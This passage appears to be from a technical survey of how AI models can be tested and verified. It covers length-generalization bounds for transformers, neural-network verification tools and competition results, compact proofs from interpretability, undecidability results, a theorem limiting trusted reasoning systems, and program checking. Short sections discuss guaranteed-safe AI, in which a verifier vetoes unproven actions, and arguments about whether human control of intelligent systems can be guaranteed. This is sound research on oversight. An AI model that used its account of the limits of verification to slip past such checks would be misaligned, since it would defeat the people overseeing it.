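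Whether a sufficient test length can be computed for deeper transformers depends on how they round numbers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* using C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs accept or reject a string by comparing counts. One C-RASP program checks that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep. It requires the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets to stay between 0 and 4 at every position and to be 0 at the end. The program has depth two because it counts brackets and then checks those counts across all positions.

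C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. Transformers that also round inside attention can count only up to some fixed limit, and they match a weaker version of C-RASP that has no subtraction.

For the weaker version, Yang and colleagues proved that the sufficient test length is at most exponential in the size of the program. They combine the specification and the program under test into a single program that accepts a string exactly when the two differ on it. They then translate this program into a logic that can refer to other positions only by checking whether something was true earlier in the string. The resulting formula can be exponentially longer than the program. But if a formula in this logic accepts any string, it accepts one of length at most polynomial in the formula's size. So if the specification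 and the program ever differ, they differ on some string of at most exponential length.

The exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's can be very short, since a million takes 20 binary digits to write. A tester can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything only by trying that one string. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^p a's. At 16 bits, no test on strings shorter than 65,536 symbols would reveal that it accepts anything.

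For full C-RASP, no computable bound exists, even for programs of depth two. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution.

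They first break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A string represents a solution through the number of times each letter occurs in it. For addition, the program only has to check that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The string therefore has to set out the multiplication in full, with a second copy of some letters, written here as Y and Z, to mark the divisions. The string for 3 × 2 = 6 is

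x x x z z z y Z Z Z Y z z z y Z Z Z Y

which has three x's, two y's and six z's. The program checks that y and Y alternate, that at every y the number of z's exceeds the number of Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y the two numbers are equal. These checks force every block to have the same length as the block of x's. The program then joins the strings for all the steps and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it appears.

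If a computable test length existed for C-RASP, an algorithm could decide whether any given equation has a solution. It would build the program for that equation, run it on every string up to the bound, and conclude that there was no solution if the program rejected them all. No such algorithm is possible, so the sufficient test length must grow faster than any computable function of program size. The length is still finite for each size, and a mathematician may be able to prove that two particular programs agree, but no general procedure can take a size limit and return a length at which the tester can stop.

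This is compatible with earlier results, which rely on extra restrictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a test length of order T² suffices for certain one-layer C-RASP programs with constants up to T, and found a computable bound for some two-layer programs. But their two-layer class excludes constant terms, such as the 4 in the bracket program, and cannot recognise brackets with limited nesting. Izzo and colleagues limited how sharply each layer's output can change when its input changes slightly, and transformers appear to need such sharp changes to run C-RASP programs.

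The definition of the idealised model leaves open whether arithmetic inside attention is rounded or exact on longer inputs. If it is rounded, a sufficient test length can be computed, but the model cannot count beyond a limit. If it is exact, the model may be able to count without limit, but in general nobody can compute how long the tests must be. Two testers could therefore disagree about whether the same deployed model "has learned to count" because they have extended it in different ways.

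### Why a few long samples can beat many short ones

Even where the sufficient length can be computed, testing every string up to that length is usually impossible. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) examines what a random sample can establish instead. It covers fixed-precision transformers whose only information about position is that each token can attend only to earlier ones.

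Their starting point is that such a transformer behaves like an automaton that may stay in the same state when it reads a symbol but can never return to a state it has left. An attention head adds up contributions from earlier tokens. After enough copies of the same contribution, the sum overflows to infinity and further copies make no difference. Text that the model has already read also stays in its input. The information that affects later outputs can therefore change only in one direction, like a set of counters that go up to a limit and never down.

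To compare a model with a specification, Henry and colleagues build one such automaton from both. It enters a special state as soon as their outputs differ, and never leaves it. Suppose the specification accepts any string that starts with "a" and contains a "b", while the model also requires another "a" after the "b". They disagree on "aaaaab". Only the first "a" and the "b" change the automaton's state, so deleting the other letters leaves "ab", on which they still disagree. The same deletion works on any string, so every disagreement also shows up on some string of at most C symbols, where C is the number of steps in the longest possible chain of state changes.

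Lemma 3.1 gives two upper bounds on the length of this chain. Suppose the model has L layers, lists of D numbers and attention heads that each handle h of those numbers, and let L′, D′ and h′ be the same quantities for the specification. Let q be the number of values the arithmetic can represent, s the number of different symbols, and r a number of copies that always makes a sum of positive values overflow. The bounds are

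C₀ = r[L × D × q^(h+1) + L′ × D′ × q^(h′+1)] + 1

C₁ = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! × s!)

If the model and the specification agree on every string up to the smaller of the lengths C₀ and C₁, they agree on every string. C₀ grows in proportion to the number of layers, but exponentially with the size of the attention heads. C₁ does not depend on the width of the model but grows very quickly with the number of symbols.

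With ten layers, r = 1,000 and two symbols, C₁ is about 50 million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead, it exceeds 10^14,000. C₀ is then the smaller bound, but with 256 representable values and heads of size 64, it still exceeds 10^156. Henry and colleagues say that their results predict how the required length grows but do not yet give realistic numbers for particular models. They also proved that any bound on the chain must grow at least in proportion to q and to the number of layers.

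Short random strings are inefficient tests because few of them go far enough along the chain. Suppose the task is to say whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about once in 335,000 tries, so most sets of such strings would include no "yes" case. At 75 letters, a random string contains all of them about 92% of the time.

Theorem 4.2 makes this precise for a model trained on N random strings of up to K symbols. As long as the automaton can still change state, at least one of the s possible symbols will change it, so each random symbol moves it forward with probability at least 1/s. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If the model fits all its training strings, then with high probability its error rate on random strings of up to any length M ≥ K is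 at most

(s/(s − 1)) × B / (N × a(K))

where B depends mainly on the size of the model and the specification, the precision of the arithmetic, and the confidence required.

Suppose there are two symbols and C = 20. Below length 20, a(K) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many samples are used. At length 20, a(K) is about one in a million, because the automaton might need all 20 symbols to be the right ones. At length 21, a(K) is 11 times larger, so the guarantee needs 11 times fewer samples. At length 40, a(K) is about 56%, and the guarantee needs roughly 590,000 times fewer samples than at length 20. Longer strings than that help little, because a(K) cannot exceed 100%. Henry and colleagues also constructed cases in which the expected error does depend on N and a(K) in this way, so the pattern is not just the result of a loose proof.

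A related result lets a tester who had no part in the training use the failure rate at tested lengths to bound the rate at longer ones. With two symbols and C = 20, if the model fails on at most 0.1% of random strings of up to 90 symbols, it fails on fewer than 0.3% of random strings of up to any greater length. By the rule of three, 3,000 passes on random strings of up to 90 symbols, with no failures, establish the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence. This extension to longer strings relies on knowledge of the model's structure, because sampling alone could not justify it. However, the result bounds only the proportion of random strings that fail, so the model could still fail on every string that anyone wants to use.

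Henry and colleagues tested the predicted trade-off on ordinary transformers with 32-bit arithmetic and standard training. The tasks were to detect a certain number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, to detect whether every letter had appeared, and to list which letters had already followed the current one. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly and evaluated them on strings five times as long. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of samples needed. More complex targets needed more and longer samples. The size of the trained model mattered less than the theory allows.

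### Learners that detect only sameness

In all these positive results, longer inputs eventually stop containing anything new to the machine. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a preprint on neuroscience and machine learning, He and Wu (2027) generalize this into a distinction between coordinates and coincidences. A coordinate is a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position, a count or a time. A coincidence is whether two things are the same or different, so it has the same two possible values at every length.

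One example is a program that reverses a string. One version stores each symbol under its position, so if it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in its training determines what it does at position 41. Another version adds one to a counter for each symbol it reads. When it answers, it looks up the symbol it last stored at the counter's current value, then subtracts one from the counter. It uses the counter's value only to check whether it matches a stored one. For binary strings, its next action depends on whether it is reading or answering, which symbol it is reading, and which symbol it has found. These combine into eight possible situations, all of which occur in strings of up to two symbols.

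He and Wu proved that for any learner whose answers depend on a coordinate, and for any training length, another learner behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input. This is an instance of philosophers' rival-rule problem. But if a learner uses only coincidences, the present symbol, and a fixed number of internal states and stored records, it can face only finitely many situations and so follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails on an input of some length, and He and Wu call the largest of these lengths N_teach. A learner that is correct on every input up to length N_teach is correct on every input its memory can hold.

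They also define a smaller length, N*, such that inputs up to that length cover every situation that can arise in a particular procedure. N* is 2 for reversal and 9 for binary addition. Testing up to N* is sufficient only if the learner matches the procedure's internal steps, including how it moves its counters and what it stores. A tester who sees only the answers has to test up to N_teach, which grows with the number of internal states available to the learner.

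In their experiments, He and Wu built the counters and the memory by hand and trained a neural network to control them. They trained it on six tasks, with inputs of up to 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols. All 72 runs fitted their training data, but none of the 21 runs trained on inputs shorter than N* worked reliably on long ones. For reversal, training on strings of up to five symbols was always enough, and with larger counters these systems reversed a string of a million symbols without error. For addition, systems trained on sums of up to ten symbols, just above N*, learned a rule that failed on longer sums. Those trained on sums of up to 20 symbols added 99.2% to 100% of pairs of 100-bit numbers exactly.

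A tester can sometimes detect that a system relies on a coordinate, such as the step number, without running long inputs. In experiments by He and Wu, some systems received the step number as an extra input, and adding a constant to it gave a short string the step numbers of a long one. This changed 33% to 55% of the answers from systems trained on modular arithmetic, whose accuracy at length 500 was 29% to 67%. It changed at most 0.05% of the answers from systems trained on reversal, duplication and stack operations, which made no errors at length 500. The test requires access to the system's internal inputs, and a system that passes may still depend on a coordinate that the tester did not shift.

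### Which assumptions hold for deployed language models

The results cover different classes of systems and require different amounts of testing. Each assumes that the specification belongs to the class it covers.

| Result | Systems covered | Tests required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton theorem | Automata with at most m states | Every string up to n + m − 2 | Same answer on every string |
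| Izzo and colleagues | One-layer limit transformers with limits on weights, precision and score gaps | Every string up to the bound | Nearly the same output on every string |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformers of limited size that round everywhere | Every string up to an exponential length | Same answer on every string |
| Henry and colleagues, Lemma 3.1 | Fixed-precision transformers of known size without position information | Every string up to the smaller of C₀ and C₁ | Same output on every string |
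| Henry and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 | The same | A perfect fit to enough random training strings of at least C symbols | Low error rate on longer random strings |
| He and Wu | Learners with a limited number of states that use only coincidences | Every input up to N_teach | Correct on every input that fits in memory |

The size limit is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because a model's developer knows how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how it rounds numbers. Outside testers of a commercial model may not know these details. The tester of an unknown automaton usually has to guess the size limit.

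Deployed models use fixed precision, as the theory assumes, but most also receive information about each token's position, which Henry and colleagues leave out. They extended their theory to attention heads that see only the last W tokens, as a simplified stand-in for position information. This multiplies C₀ by WL + 1, and a random symbol's guaranteed chance of moving the automaton forward falls from 1/s to 1/s^(WL+1). They think rotary encoding, a common way of representing position, is harder to analyse. Their proofs also assume that the order in which rounded numbers are added does not affect the result, which is not generally true on the hardware that runs language models.

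Most tasks people give language models don't meet the requirement that the specification belong to the class. Nobody can write an exact specification of a good summary, let alone one in the form of a small transformer. Even an exact specification can fall outside the class. For example, a transformer that rounds everywhere cannot decide whether a string contains more a's than b's for strings of every length. The idealised version of such a model must therefore give a wrong answer on some string, even if it passes every test up to a length of a billion.

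A tester also cannot check every short string when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Random sampling avoids the need to, but if the samples are drawn uniformly, the guarantee is about gibberish that users almost never send. Henry and colleagues can use some other distributions instead, provided these produce enough long strings and the tester can calculate how often a string reaches the end of the chain.

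A small model with a narrow task, such as checking the format of messages written in a few symbols, can meet the assumptions more easily. If its arithmetic allowed only a handful of values, the bounds might fall to testable lengths. Henry and colleagues leave open whether training at such low precision would give realistic bounds. For a deployed language model, a sufficient test length also helps only if it is shorter than the context window. Otherwise, testing every string up to that length would include every input the model can accept.

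## Proofs about a model that do not run it on each input

A tester who knows the sufficient test length still has to run the model on every input up to that length. A proof can avoid those runs by deriving from the model's weights what the outputs can be across a whole region of inputs, much as a mathematician can show that n² + n is even for every whole number n without trying them all.

### Bounding the output over a region

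Most neural networks alternate two operations: they form weighted sums of their inputs, then apply a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2. Between 0 and 1 the second term is zero, so y = x. Between 1 and 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

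Interval arithmetic estimates this range by replacing each number in the calculation with the interval it could lie in. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2, so the estimated range is [−1, 2].

This result is sound, meaning that the interval contains every value y can take. If the specification requires y to stay below 3, one short calculation has proved it for infinitely many inputs. But the interval is also loose, meaning wider than the true range of y, so a verifier that relied on it to check whether y stays below 1.5 would have to return "unknown", although the claim is true. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x, so it allows ReLU(x) to equal 2 while ReLU(x − 1) equals 0, which is impossible for any single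 x.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x in [0, 2]. Splitting this region at x = 1 fixes the sign of x − 1 in each half, so each ReLU becomes linear. In the left half y = x, which lies in [0, 1]. In the right half the x's cancel and y = 1, so the exact range over the whole region is [0, 1]. This works only if the verifier keeps the terms as formulas until they cancel. If it computed an interval for each term and then subtracted, the right half would give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Cutting the whole region into 200 pieces of width 0.01 would narrow the interval result to [0, 1.01], but no number of pieces would make it exact.

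Better methods enclose each ReLU between straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between z and (z + 1)/2. Setting z = x − 1 puts ReLU(x − 1) between x − 1 and x/2. Since y = x − ReLU(x − 1) in this region, y is at least x/2 and at most 1, which gives the exact range without a split. Zero is also a valid lower line for ReLU(z), but it would give an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. Verification tools therefore search for the lines that give the tightest bounds and carry those bounds forward from layer to layer, a method called bound propagation.

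In larger networks the linear bounds are rarely exact, so tools also split the problem into cases, according to whether the input to a ReLU unit is positive or negative. Each unit whose input could be either doubles the number of possible cases, and 300 such units give about 2 × 10^90. A tool can avoid most of them by computing bounds for a case first and splitting it further only if the bounds do not settle the question.

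Every known method for exactly verifying ReLU networks takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. It is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula made up of clauses such as "a or b or c", where each variable is 0 or 1. For this clause, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if any of them is 1. The network has one such unit per clause, plus some units that rule out values between 0 and 1. A permitted input makes every clause unit output 0 exactly when it satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always tell whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT, for which every known method also takes exponential time in the worst case.

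### What verification tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property the outputs must have and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Thirteen tools took part, and the two tracks had 30 sets of problems. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), listed eight teams and 25 sets.

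The 94% depends on which problems people submitted. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% by running a standard search for counterexamples and then bound propagation without splitting. On a set of 60 problems about image classifiers, chosen to include many that α,β-CROWN had solved slowly or not at all, the winner solved 63%.

One long-standing set of verification problems concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

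Many of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image changes the network's classification. A colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can move by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 5^3072 altered images, or about 10^2147, and one proof covers them all. Testing a random sample could not establish this, but the proof applies only to altered versions of that one image, not to other photographs.

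Robustness also varies from image to image. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network trained with provable robustness in mind. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was both correct and robust for 66.0% of the images, and ran out of time on 6.6%.

Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition, the largest of which has 138 million weights. A language model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large. The two vision transformers, which are closer to language models in design, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. The team that proposed them had shrunk and simplified them to make verification possible. Adding layers also makes verification harder, because looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next. If each layer only doubled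 the width of the bounds, 80 layers would widen them by a factor of about 10^24.

The properties to be proved also differ for text, because a token is one item from a list and there is no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. One set of problems, safeNLP, does concern sentences, including questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. It uses a language model to turn each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then takes the smallest box that contains those lists. The tools had to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units gives the same classification everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers.

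### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (2026) that nobody can ever prove a general property of a large neural network. In his view, the only complete theory of such a network is a catalogue of its billions of weights, and the only way to use the catalogue is to run the network. He compares such a network to a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the multiplier passes 120 tests, the tester has learned only that those 120 answers are right.

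This argument rules out too much, because the tools in the competition start from just such a catalogue of weights and still prove properties of whole regions of inputs without running the network on each one. But Worden's comparison does help explain why a proof can be long. If a network's weights have no more structure than a random table, a proof may have to go through them almost entry by entry. If the weights carry out a simple procedure, understanding that procedure might make the proof much shorter.

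*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on small one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Broadly, such a model can do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what procedure, such as this one, a network's weights carry out.

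A simplified model shows how this explanation shortens a proof. The model receives four whole numbers from 1 to 64. Each number t has a positive attention weight w(t) and adds w(t) × V(t, o) to the score of every answer o. The model outputs the answer with the highest score. Proving it correct by running it on every input would take 64^4 runs, about 16.8 million.

Now fix the true maximum m and one wrong answer o, and let D(t) = V(t, m) − V(t, o), which measures how far the number t favours the right answer over the wrong one. The input contains m at least once, and the other three numbers can be anything up to m. The worst input repeats the most harmful number three times, so the right answer beats o on every such input exactly when

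w(m)D(m) + 3 × (the smallest value of w(t)D(t) for t ≤ m) > 0

Checking this for every combination of m, o and t takes about 131,000 small calculations. For inputs of ten numbers, the 3 becomes a 9 and the number of calculations stays the same, while testing every input would take about 10^18 runs.

An even shorter proof compares each number's support for m only with its support for its own strongest wrong answer, which reduces the work to several thousand calculations. But the strongest wrong answer may be 12 for one number and 40 for another, and the proof adds up the differences as if they all involved the same wrong answer. The bound is looser because, like interval arithmetic, the proof combines worst cases that cannot occur together.

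A loose bound can still be useful, because the proof need not show that the model is always right. If the check succeeds for every maximum above 32 and fails for the rest, the model must be right whenever at least one of the four numbers exceeds 32. That guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − (1/2)^4, or 93.75%, on random inputs.

Real transformers have more terms than this, so their proofs have more cases. Gross and colleagues found that explanations of different depth gave proofs of different length, and that an explanation more faithful to the model gave a tighter bound. They could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies numbers to the output. The main obstacle was that small errors with no pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms that are each equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001. Their sum will usually be around 0.1 in size, but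 a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a sum of size 10. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates, but the result would no longer be a proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a general way to grade explanations, and lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The program has to justify the bound from the weights, so a bad explanation should give a weak bound or a long proof, not a false guarantee. The method could in principle apply to any network, but someone has to find a good explanation first. Gross and colleagues left more complex tasks and models with more kinds of component to future work.

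### Questions about texts of every length

The networks in the competition take inputs of a fixed size, whereas an idealised transformer takes texts of any length. A basic question about such a transformer is whether it accepts at least one text. Many other questions reduce to this one, including whether a model ever deviates from its specification.

How hard this question is depends on how the transformer handles attention and rounding. Besides their own proof that no algorithm can answer it for transformers that compute attention exactly, Yang and colleagues list results for several other designs:

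- Sälzer and colleagues proved in 2025 that the question is undecidable for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length and whose attention averages over all the tokens tied for the highest score.
- In 2026 they proved the same for transformers whose attention gives every token equal weight.
- Bergsträßer and colleagues found in 2026 that the question is EXPSPACE-complete if each attention head selects a single token. An algorithm exists, but in the worst case it needs an amount of memory that grows exponentially with a power of the size of the transformer's description.

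The last result limits verification more severely than NP-completeness does, because mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm exists for EXPSPACE-complete problems. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems remains possible, though few experts expect one.

If a question is undecidable, no algorithm can answer it for every transformer of the stated kind, but a verifier may still be able to answer it for a particular one. People sometimes overlook this when they cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI model. The theorem is only that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

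The theorem shows only that every algorithm fails on some program, and that program may be nothing like the model in question. For any one program, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", and a trivial algorithm that always prints that answer is right about it. The difficulty is finding the correct answer and proving it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any fixed, consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about particular programs. To apply this to an AI model, someone would have to show that the statement about the model is one of them.

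Developers also choose which programs to write, so a programmer who needs a proof that a program stops can restrict it to loops with a fixed number of repetitions. A deployed language model does a fixed maximum amount of work per token and accepts finitely many inputs, so an algorithm can in principle settle any exactly stated question about its responses by trying every input. Rice's theorem does not rule out such an algorithm, but trying every input would take too much computation.

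Rice's theorem does not cover properties that concern how a program works rather than which function it computes. One such property is whether a program stops within 100 steps on every input. In 100 steps it can read at most about 100 symbols, so an algorithm can decide the question by trying all inputs up to roughly that length. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes a related point, finding that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an algorithm can recognise traits such as being contained or moral. The paper responds to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that no general method could guarantee human control over intelligent systems, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. Fox's finding removes one argument that such a method is impossible, but it does not supply the method.

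### A limit on systems that people trust

Self-reference can also be used to argue that a trustworthy system must fail at some tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that may answer a question or say "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it is never wrong when it gives an answer.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or for some other reason.
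- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system can have all three.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always responds eventually, and its task is to determine whether a given program halts. A program G runs A on G's own code, then loops forever if A's response is that G halts and stops at once if A gives any other response.

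If A outputs "G halts", then G loops forever and A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore give some other response, and G then halts. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can conclude that G halts, even though A can never output that conclusion.

The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes fail to respond. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, and to deciding whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A always responds and does not enter such states itself. Another version requires only rough calibration instead of accuracy, so the probabilities A gives can be wrong by up to 0.25. If such a system always responds, there is a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but for which A always answers "don't know".

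The argument also has a version with a time limit. The program runs A to predict whether the program itself will halt within T steps. It halts if A outputs "no" and otherwise runs forever. A "yes" would therefore be wrong, and so would a "no" that came early enough for the program to halt before the limit. An accurate A that runs for less than about T steps must therefore output "don't know", although a proof of a few lines shows that the program does not halt in time. This version matters more in practice because every real system has limited time.

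The theorem depends heavily on its definitions. The human's proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate. If that assumption rests on tests, the human has strictly proved only that G halts if A is accurate. A could state this conditional claim without contradicting itself, but the task allows only an unconditional answer.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system fails it if it cannot solve even one problem that some human can. No individual human seems to meet it. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will halt, loops forever if she says yes, and halts otherwise. Alice cannot correctly say yes, but a friend who trusts her never to make a false claim can work out that the program will halt. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior to AI, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number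 of interesting problems.

The theorem leaves open whether anyone can establish that a model is accurate. It implies only that a model established to be accurate must decline to answer certain questions, which the proof constructs from the model itself. If G had to contain a trillion weights, at one token each, it would be a million times longer than a million-token context window. A program that calls the model over the internet could be much shorter. Panigrahy and Sharan think such self-referential programs may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

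### Specifying harm and trusting the machine

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that high-stakes systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Such a proof could cover situations nobody has tested, including ones an adversary is looking for.

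A separate program could provide the guarantee without a proof about the network's weights. It would block any action that lacked a proof of safety, so the guarantee would hold whatever the network proposed. Worden favours this approach because he thinks proofs about the network itself are hopeless, whereas a safety argument can rely on the program's power to veto the network's outputs. From ordinary engineering, he gives the steam locomotive as an example of a complicated device with a simple general property. It almost never leaves the rails, so its safety case need not cover streets, fields and beaches.

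Critics usually object that nobody can write an exact specification of harm. An assistant can do harm by giving misleading advice, flattering someone into a bad decision or revealing a secret, and whether it has done so depends on what people know and want. Worden accepts that the world model would therefore have to represent people and societies as well as physics. Fox treats precision as a separate obstacle, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that "everything precise is so remote from everything that we normally think".

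This happens even in the narrow case of the safeNLP problems. The intended property is that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its classification. The tools instead check a property of a box drawn around the rewordings that the researchers generated. Another rewording might lie outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning might lie inside it. The intended property could therefore be false even if the proof about the box is correct.

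The objection is much weaker for narrow requirements. "Never transfer more than $1,000 without approval" is easy to state exactly, and a proof that a model obeys it would be valuable even though it would exclude only one kind of harm. Arithmetic, file formats and many control systems also have exact specifications. The objection still applies to a guarantee that a general-purpose assistant will never cause harm, which is the guarantee people most want.

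James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof about a program concerns an abstract machine that follows its rules perfectly, but the program runs on a physical machine, and only observation can support the claim that the physical machine behaves like the abstract one. No proof can rule out a faulty chip, for example. Fetzer is right, but a sound proof still limits the remaining doubt to whether the hardware and supporting software work as described, and engineers can test these on many other programs.

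Many verification methods treat a neural network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers say its proofs do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

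The competition's organisers have had trouble with cases close to the boundary of what a property allows. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different version could give a different verdict in borderline cases.

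The verifier can also have bugs. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. A wrong proof is harder to expose than a wrong counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but refuting a proof requires finding a counterexample that the verifier missed. One set of problems therefore uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

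## Checking each answer instead of the model

Many of a model's answers, like the counterexamples in the verification competition, are easy to check. One multiplication would show whether two proposed factors of RSA-2048 are right, no matter how the model found them or how often it fails on other numbers.

Someone who relies on a model for one answer needs only a check that would reject that answer if it were wrong, and doesn't need to know that the model is right on every input. The check can be a short program that people understand, so they can establish that it works without knowing how the model works. Computer scientists call this approach program checking. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, who developed its theory in the late 1980s, required a checker to be different from, and simpler than, any known program for the task.

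### A random check of a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but no known method takes only about n². In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product in about n² steps.

Suppose a program returns an n × n matrix C and the user wants to know whether C = AB. The user flips a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. Each of the three multiplications is of a matrix by a list, so each takes about n² steps. If C = AB, the two results always match.

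For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program returns a matrix C with 23 in place of 22. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (23, 50), so the check catches it. Of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

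If C ≠ AB, the matrix D = AB − C has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d × r_j plus terms that depend only on the other coin flips. Once those flips are fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent repetitions all miss it with probability at most 2^-k.

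For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. Twenty rounds of the check take at most about 6 × 10^9 multiplications and leave an error chance below one in a million. Another 20 rounds reduce it to below one in 10^12. By the rule of three, lowering a bound on a failure rate by the same factor would take a million times as many tests.

The guarantee also holds for any A and B, even a pair an adversary chose to make the program fail, because the randomness comes from the user's coin flips and not from how the inputs were chosen. The program must return C before it has access to r, and the arithmetic must be exact, since rounding could make the two results differ slightly even for a correct product.

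### Random tests that reach a whole input space

Freivalds' check on one product doesn't show whether the next will be correct. For some functions, though, a few hundred random tests are enough to obtain right answers on every input. The standard example is the linearity test, which Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) developed in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*.

Take a program f that reads 300 bits and returns one bit. It has 2^300 possible inputs, about 2 × 10^90. Suppose the specification is a linear function, which means that

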